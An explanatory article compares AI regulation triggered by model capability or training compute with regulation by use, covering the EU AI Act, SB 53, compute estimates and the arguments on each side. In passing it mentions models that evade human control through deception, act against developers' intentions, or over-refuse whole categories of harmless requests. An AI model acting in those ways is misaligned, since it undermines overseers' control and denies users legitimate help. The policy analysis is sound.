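# Regulating AI by model capability versus by use and deployment context

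## What AI rules can attach to: models, uses and developers

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what brings someone under the law. A capability trigger is a legal condition based on what an AI model can do, which a regulator can test directly or estimate from the amount of computing used to train it. Use-based regulation depends on the purpose or effect of a particular application, such as ranking job applicants, whatever model it uses. Entity-based regulation covers the companies that develop the most advanced models, based on their size, spending or activity.

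American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's primer for lawmakers. Journalists describe both Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 as landmark AI legislation. But Colorado's law concerns biased decisions about consumers, while California's concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so a company can easily be subject to only one of them.

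Suppose a developer trains one large model and sells access to it to three customers. A tutoring company builds it into a homework helper for schoolchildren. An employer uses it to screen job applicants. A security firm, which clients hire to find weak points in their networks by breaking into them, uses it to look for flaws in software. The developer has also used the model in-house since before the first sale, to write code and help design experiments for the next model.

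Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that the same kind of general model can support decisions on hiring, lending and housing, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers. Each use raises a different concern: discrimination in hiring, unsuitable material in stories, breaches of client confidentiality in legal drafts, and security holes in code. Older predictive systems, which developers built for a single task such as credit scoring, raised much the same concerns about fairness and accountability wherever they were used, so one set of rules could cover most of them.

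### The model and the system around it

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, images or predictions. An AI system is one or more models together with the other components that make a usable product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The other components can restrict what a model does, as when a filter blocks harmful requests, or extend it. For example, scaffolding, software that lets a model plan and use tools, can turn a model into an agent that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

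The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models and AI systems separately. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to European Commission guidance, an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will count as a system because it has some form of interface.

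The developer in the example therefore has one model, and four systems run on it. Capability triggers attach to the model, while use rules mostly attach to a system or to the people who sell and operate it. The EU Act divides these people into providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The employer is a deployer, and the tutoring company is the provider of the homework helper, even though it had no part in training the model.

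### Development, release and internal deployment

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. During pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, they refine it with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers. They then integrate the model into a system and deploy that system, putting it to use for its intended purpose. Bengio and colleagues distinguish deployment from model release, in which the developer gives others access to the model itself, either as a download or through a controlled online connection.

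A company can deploy an AI system without offering it to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already doing useful work, unlike one that staff are still developing. The word "exclusively" would exclude a model like the one in the example, which is also on sale. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the word and count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition is more useful here because the developer's research use carries the same risks whether or not a tutoring company also subscribes to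 the model.

Laws differ on whether a developer's internal use of a model counts as deployment. Kwon and Casper read SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as saying that a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Both laws add separate duties on internal use, including confidential quarterly summaries of the developer's risk assessments, but some of these duties apply to "extensive" internal use, a term neither law defines. Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act would still cover most models in real operational use inside a company, because the developer has to build them into a system first, though they say key boundaries remain untested.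 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, also concludes that in most cases one could interpret "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release.

### Counting computation

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form much like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. This unit is easily confused with FLOPS, which chip makers often use to abbreviate operations per second, a measure of speed.

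Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running without interruption would take less than twelve days. The European Commission estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

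A compute threshold is a legal capability trigger that uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Training compute excludes inference, the computing needed each time someone uses the model.

### Capability, propensity and access

Discussions of AI often conflate three properties of a system. Capability is what the model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Access is the set of tools, permissions and network connections available to the running system.

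The clearest official separation of capabilities, propensities and "affordances" is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists them separately as possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission published the voluntary code in July 2025 to help providers comply with the AI Act. The chapter lists the ability to manipulate or deceive as a capability and the tendency to do so as a propensity. Skill in using tools is a capability, while access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure is an affordance, as is the level of human oversight. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

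In the example, capability is nearly the same across the systems because they all run on the same model. If the model can find exploitable flaws in software for the security firm, it can also do so inside the homework helper, where it is surrounded only by a chat window and a filter. The employer's main problem is the model's propensity. It might mark down applicants from certain groups, and a test of its hacking skill would not reveal that.

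In-house use changes both a model's propensity and its access. Kwon and Casper report that in their own research, leading companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can have permissions no customer gets, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Two copies of a model can therefore score almost the same on a capability test but pose quite different risks. In recital 110 of the AI Act, EU legislators describe systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, but also as depending on its autonomy and access to tools.

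A regulator could in principle write a rule on each property. An access rule limits which tools, permissions and networks a running system may have, whatever its stated purpose. Unlike a use rule, it would bind both the developer's research system and the security firm's tool if they could reach the same networks.

### Triggers and duties, before harm and after it

A rule's trigger determines who it applies to, and its duty is what those people must then do, which may be to report, run tests, obtain a licence or pay compensation. Trigger and duty vary independently, so a capability trigger can come with light duties, though critics sometimes treat such triggers as a synonym for heavy regulation. SB 53 covers the most advanced models and mainly requires their large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with civil penalties for those who fail to. It does not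 require a licence. Some researchers have proposed requiring one for training runs above a compute threshold, which would attach a far heavier duty to the same kind of trigger.

Use rules span a similar range. Some states only require a disclaimer on deceptive AI-generated campaign material, while nearly all prohibit deepfake intimate images made without consent. Colorado's 2024 act, as first written, required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with risk management programmes and impact assessments. In the EU, a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, determines whether it is high-risk and must meet a set of detailed requirements. For a small company that sells hiring software, these requirements can be a much greater burden than SB 53, which usually imposes nothing on a company of that size.

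Duties also differ in whether they apply before or after harm occurs. The Institute for Law & AI classes licensing and pre-deployment testing as preventive measures, and incident reporting and content takedown orders as responses. Liability has elements of both, because courts award compensation after the harm, but the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. Prevention is more valuable when a harm is fast or impossible to reverse, but it requires legislators to predict the harm, and a rule based on a poor prediction can block a good deal of harmless activity. Developers bear the initial cost of preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers. Under liability, victims bear the harm first and then have to seek compensation, which is slow and may fail.

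Rules triggered by either use or capability can apply before or after something goes wrong. A use rule can require an employer to check its screening tool for bias before any applicant sees it, or it can rely on rejected applicants to sue. Rules triggered by capability mostly apply in advance, though SB 53 also uses a capability trigger to require incident reports.

### One model in four settings

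The table shows when each kind of rule would apply in the example, and to whom. It describes typical designs, so a particular statute may be broader or narrower.

| Setting | Capability trigger | Use rule | Developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | Reaches the developer, at training or release | Reaches the tutoring company if the rule covers education or products for children, from launch | Reaches the developer once it meets the size or spending test |
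| Screening of job applicants | Reaches the developer, at training or release | Reaches the employer, and often the seller of the tool, before first use or after an unfair decision | Reaches the developer once it meets the test |
| Security testing | Reaches the developer, at training or release | Normally allows testing with the owner's permission; reaches anyone who breaks in without it, usually afterwards | Reaches the developer once it meets the test |
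| Developer's internal research | Reaches the developer if the law covers training or internal use; if the law waits for release, not until then | Reaches the developer only if legislators list such research as a regulated use | Reaches the developer once it meets the test, even if it never sells the model |

The capability trigger produces nearly the same result in the first three rows because all three involve the same model. A regulator relying on it could learn a lot about how well the model can break into computers but nothing about how the employer treats applicants. The developer rule has the same limitation, and it also depends on legislators having picked the right companies. Use rules fit the employer well but are weakest in the last row, where outsiders also see least. Kwon and Casper observe that a product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from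 researchers and competitors. A system used only inside the company generates none of these, so regulators depend largely on what the developer chooses or is required to disclose.

Use-based rules depend on what an actor intends to do with an AI system, such as teach a child, fill a vacancy or break into a network. But the system may act in ways that no user or developer intended.

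## The case for triggers based on capability and compute

The argument for regulating AI by capability took its present form in 2023 and 2024, mostly in papers by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and their co-authors. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained why the most advanced models might need their own rules. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for using training compute to identify those models. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared compute thresholds with two other kinds and proposed a different use for each.

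The 2023 paper has 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, not every author endorses every claim. It concerns "frontier AI", meaning highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Foundation models are much the same as the EU's general-purpose AI models. Such dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, hacking with catastrophic effect and evading human control through deception. The authors did not think any 2023 model had reached that level. They left out narrow models, such as one built to find toxic molecules, because their makers can foresee the harm and the law can target it directly.

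### From unpredictable uses to duties on the developer

Supporters of these triggers argue that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Developers offer these models through chatbots, downloads and APIs that any industry can use. Many of the rules governments had proposed by 2023 covered particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues considered such rules valuable but incomplete, because a regulator who watches a small set of known users will miss a dangerous ability that someone else discovers. Criminals and hostile governments are also much harder to regulate than a hospital or a power company.

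A legal commentary on the EU Act, Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, compares a high-risk application to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which manufacturers can fit to civilian or military aircraft. The comparison suits abilities that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as designing a pathogen, but it suits others badly. Anderljung and colleagues themselves point out that the same copywriting skill can produce a company newsletter or propaganda, and that the developer often cannot see which.

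Developers may also discover a dangerous ability only after training the model. A model's loss, roughly its error rate on its training task, falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but individual skills are less regular. Researchers have recorded sudden improvements in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Sceptics replied that these jumps are a "mirage" created by the scoring, because a test that accepts only exactly correct answers can show a leap where a test with partial credit would show a gradual rise. Anderljung and colleagues answer that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. They add that nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit measure will predict the leap.

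Some abilities appear only after release. Users found that language models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step, and that access to a calculator or search engine improves them further. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Testing only before release would miss discoveries like these, so the authors want developers to keep testing afterward.

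A more recent example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic presents as a general-purpose model. According to Mondaq, its strength in cybersecurity seems to come from a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. People without security training could reportedly use it to find vulnerabilities and build working exploits. The case supports the claim that dangerous skills can grow out of ordinary ones, although Anthropic found this one in time to restrict access to selected partners.

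The third premise is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. Thieves could also steal a model before its release, which is why Anderljung and colleagues want some rules to start during development. This premise is weaker where the developer keeps the weights and sells access online, because the developer can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

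Finally, the argument depends on the developer being the party best placed to test a model and fix any problems found. Anderljung and colleagues rely on this premise more than they argue for it. Under their proposed standards, the developer would assess dangerous capabilities before release, bring in outside experts to check, and use the results to decide how widely to offer the model. It would then repeat a lighter assessment every three months or so and remain able to withdraw the model at short notice. In the example of one model with three customers, the tutoring company could do little of this. It can filter what children see, but it did not choose the training data and cannot retrain the model. The premise is weaker for harms that arise in a particular setting. For example, the employer knows which applicants it turned down, but the developer usually does not.

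Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules should apply throughout a model's life, beginning in development. They propose registration and reporting so that regulators know what developers are building, a process for writing safety standards, and some means of enforcement. Enforcement could include licensing, but they would reserve it for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of the time.

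The authors also acknowledge that the proposal depends on highly capable models remaining expensive to train. If millions of people could build one, they write, governments might do better to put more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses. They worry that licences could concentrate power in a few companies, and that rules written with industry expertise could end up favouring industry. The second worry is reasonable here, since the paper's authors included employees of three companies that such rules might cover.

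### Three thresholds and what each is for

If a duty begins during development, regulators need a trigger they can check before there is a model to test. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold, with a blanket exemption for smaller models, but made no definite recommendation.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the most suitable trigger. Chips are so expensive that developers plan large training runs in detail, and can therefore estimate the total compute beforehand. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can verify the amount without seeing the model's design or training data. The amount is also hard to manipulate, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might lower its model's score on one particular test without making the model much less useful.

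Compute is only indirectly connected to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Researchers found the relationship between compute and loss, described by scaling laws, by comparing training runs of different sizes. All these links are loose, and better algorithms weaken them further by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

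They would therefore use a compute threshold only as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the regulator and examine their models closely. Other fields of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform of that size is not necessarily harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

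A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that if its model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model without much stronger safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this type, but regulators had not yet adopted them. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better guide to risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. But capability doesn't account for how many people would want to misuse the model or how well society could defend itself.

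A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might forbid releasing a model if the release would add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

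In principle, estimated risk is the best basis for deciding whether to train or release a model, because risk is what society cares about. But nobody has data on AI-assisted attacks comparable to the decades of records engineers have on aircraft failures. Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable to determine decisions, and warn that a risk threshold would reward companies for producing low estimates. For now, they recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk, trace how a capability could lead to harm, and set capability thresholds where the risk would otherwise become too high. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on capability. The acceptable level of risk would still be a matter of judgement, and Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set it.

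The developer in the earlier example would reach the thresholds at different times. While planning its training run, it would calculate that the run will exceed the compute threshold and notify the regulator. If tests then showed that the model can break into well-defended networks, the developer would have to add safeguards such as vetting its customers. Before selling access to the security firm, it would also estimate how much those safeguards reduce the chance of a serious attack, and treat the estimate as one of several considerations.

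### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter.

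Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model was pre-trained with 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order.

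Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula is usually applied to only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens required about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

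| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Model A", an example in the European Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | None |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | EU indicative line for general-purpose models (10^23) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk (10^25) |

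A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually achieve. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives another of the Commission's examples, in which 370,000 hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips produced 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 490 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly half the rated maximum, so using the rated speed would have nearly doubled the estimate.

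Regulators must also decide which computing to count. Recital 111 of the EU Act includes computing used to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because research on scaling laws measures pre-training compute and because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest general-purpose case they knew of in 2024. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Even an accurate count of pre-training compute can therefore understate what the finished product can do. They propose testing the improved version and leaving a margin when setting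 the threshold.

### The American reporting line

The United States was the first to put a compute threshold of this kind into effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Developers had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

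The order did not require developers to red-team their models or protect the weights, though Heim and Koessler expected the duty to report would push companies to do both. The order came close to the initial filter they recommend, but they wanted companies to be able to relax their security if a model proved safe enough. The drafters aimed the general compute threshold at future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it.

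President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. California's SB 53 later adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How the EU identifies models with systemic risk

The EU put its threshold into legislation and attached more duties to it. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

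A provider first has to establish whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test based on compute and on what the model can produce. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, the Commission raised the compute threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and specified that the model should be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may qualify if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

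Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model meets this condition, or will meet it, must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. Developers can calculate compute in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends.

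Under Article 52(2), the provider can contest the presumption by presenting evidence that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Heim and Koessler consider this option essential because compute is a crude measure and is bound to include some harmless models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. Designation could cover a fairly small model that is very widely used, or one that performs far better than its compute would suggest.

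Once a model is classified, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models. Following the Code of Practice does not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament briefing, only a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that the EU has published, would do that, and the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

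These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small depends on the threshold to keep the number of models manageable, so where to set it is a practical question as well as a legal one.

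### Whether the Commission has moved the line

Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers given to it by the legislation. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026. A package of amendments to the Act entered into force on the same day. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

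The regulatory news service MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to tell member states about an update that September. In April 2026, MLex reported that the Commission had still not committed to one, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026).

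The Act's definition supports raising the compute threshold. It compares a model with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at the time, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. In 2024, they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and described a threshold one order of magnitude lower as "a very cautious approach". The largest training runs have since probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so the Act's threshold, which was once at the frontier, is now a cautious one, even though the Commission has not changed it.

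There is also a case for lowering the compute threshold. If better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models it should cover, and a higher one would miss even more. Whether to raise or lower it depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or any model above a fixed level of danger. The Act's definition and its language about risk support different answers. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds this kind of uncertainty into the law, because "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a flexible category for what regulators do not know about these models.

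### The objection that a compute line punishes size

Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, questioned compute as a proxy for risk in 2024 and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only selects which developers to examine and is not a penalty for building a large model. The steps a developer must then take to reduce risk should depend on what the examination finds, and even initial precautions should end if they prove unnecessary. They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with models of any size, and discrimination in hiring calls for rules on the application as well.

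This reply fits Executive Order 14110 well, since crossing its compute threshold led mainly to reporting. It fits the EU AI Act less well. Article 55 includes duties to mitigate risks and maintain security as well as to investigate, and a provider that believes its large model is harmless has to demonstrate this to the Commission. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that these duties may appear to go further than they recommend. They hoped that the codes of practice would match the safeguards to each model's evaluation results.

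Heim and Koessler's other defence is that compute tracks a developer's ability to pay. In 2024 they estimated that renting the chips for a 10^25 training run cost about $7 million, and about $70 million for 10^26. These estimates are low because they assume cheap chips and cover only the final run, without staff or experiments. A company that can afford such a run can probably afford to evaluate the result, while a university laboratory or small start-up will usually stay below the threshold. But Heim and Koessler also report that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a 10^25 run would cost a tenth as much after seven years, and the EU's threshold would apply to much smaller companies than it first did.

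## The case for regulating only harmful uses

Many opponents of capability triggers still want laws on AI, but they think those laws should apply to whoever does harm with a model, not to the company that built it. Some cite legal tradition and the cost of compliance for small companies. Others argue that nobody can tell from a model alone whether its output will hurt anyone, because that depends on how people use the output.

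### Punishing misuse and leaving toolmakers alone

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a prominent supporter of this view in the United States. It invests in AI start-ups and would gain from light rules on building models. Perault (2025) presents the firm's case to legislators in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with a computer is still liable. He adds that legislators don't restrict the making of hammers just because someone might use one as a weapon. His closest precedent is the internet, where Congress put no duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers exchange data over a network, or of the protocols behind websites and email. The law applied to the people and companies that used these protocols.

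This choice of precedents is selective. Governments do regulate how companies build aircraft and nuclear reactors, because a failure can kill many people at once. Perault's argument works only if a general-purpose model is more like a hammer or a protocol than an aircraft, and the two sides disagree largely about that. Ordinary product law also applies to toolmakers. As a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* acknowledges, some jurisdictions hold a manufacturer liable for a defective design if a safer one was economically feasible.

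The guide calls regulating development a "bank shot", after the billiards stroke in which a ball rebounds off a cushion before reaching its target. The firm argues that prosecuting people who commit fraud reduces fraud directly, while requiring everyone who builds a tool to assess whether fraudsters might use it does so indirectly, if at all. Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) includes the same image and the argument that rules on development would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

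Audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take money and staff time, which start-ups lack. A compute threshold would exempt most start-ups for now, but fewer as computation gets cheaper. However, a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* argues that companies will find ways around any threshold, perhaps by outsourcing their training costs, and that developers outside US jurisdiction can adapt powerful open models.

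Instead of development rules, a16z proposes a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a general-purpose tool to produce. The developer would be liable where it was clearly at fault, for example if it deliberately designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm considers the economic objection that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party best placed to prevent the harm. That appears to be the developer, since users cannot change a model's weights. The firm answers that developers would take overly broad precautions. To stop an application from ever producing illegal content under persistent manipulation, a provider might have to refuse whole categories of mostly harmless requests. This is a reason not to require developers to eliminate all risk, but negligence law normally requires only reasonable care, and the example does not show that reasonable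 care would mean refusing so many harmless requests.

Punishment after the fact also works only if someone investigates and the penalty is large enough to matter. The firm accepts the need for investigation and wants enforcement agencies to have more money, staff and technical expertise. But it also suggests capping some damages, barring claims after a fixed period from a product's release, and letting public authorities, rather than private litigants, bring some cases. These measures would protect small companies from ruinous lawsuits, but they would also weaken the deterrent on which the firm's position relies.

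a16z's opposition to rules on AI development is less complete than its slogans suggest. In its podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a16z staff want policymakers to concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing technology. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists punishing harmful uses first among nine proposals, but it also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control. Developers would have to publish basic facts about their models, including the release date, intended uses and the period the training data covers. This duty is very light, but capability would trigger it, since less powerful models would be exempt. Legislators would therefore need a way to tell which models are powerful.

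### Context that the model lacks

In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will be used.

Proponents' main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email usually looks like any other work email, and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer therefore couldn't make its model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails at all.

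Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. They write that information about pathogens is already online, and that the harder steps for an attacker are obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern general biology, so a developer could ensure that a model never helped only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context separately. The biological example depends most on when it was written, March 2024, because each generation of models changes how much help they can give with the practical steps.

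They allow some exceptions, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They think the argument applies mainly to misuse, and less strongly to bias and accidents.

If the model cannot tell good uses from bad ones, most defences have to be outside it. Email scanners can catch phishing whoever wrote it, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against giving the model more context, such as a user's personal data, to help it judge intent. They say this would breach the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs,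 and would create a new risk of data theft. They conclude that regulators are right to emphasise use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They extend the argument to AI that acts against its developer's intentions, because they expect organisations to give a system consequential powers only after it has performed reliably in less critical work.

The phishing example shows where a technical defence is likely to work, but it does not settle whom a law should bind. A legislature can require a developer to test and report what its model can do without expecting the model to recognise a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want outside testers to look for new offensive abilities, so that defenders have early warning. This is compatible with the kind of compute threshold that Heim and Koessler support, which mainly selects models for examination. *AI safety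 is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that people have to work out which is which.

By 2026 the two authors were focusing on whether restrictions were fair and would last. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* objects that limits on releasing models burden companies whose tools might be misused rather than the people who misuse them. It compares such limits to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The paper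 concedes that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. But it says open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments should use that time to make hospitals, power grids and other weak targets harder to attack.

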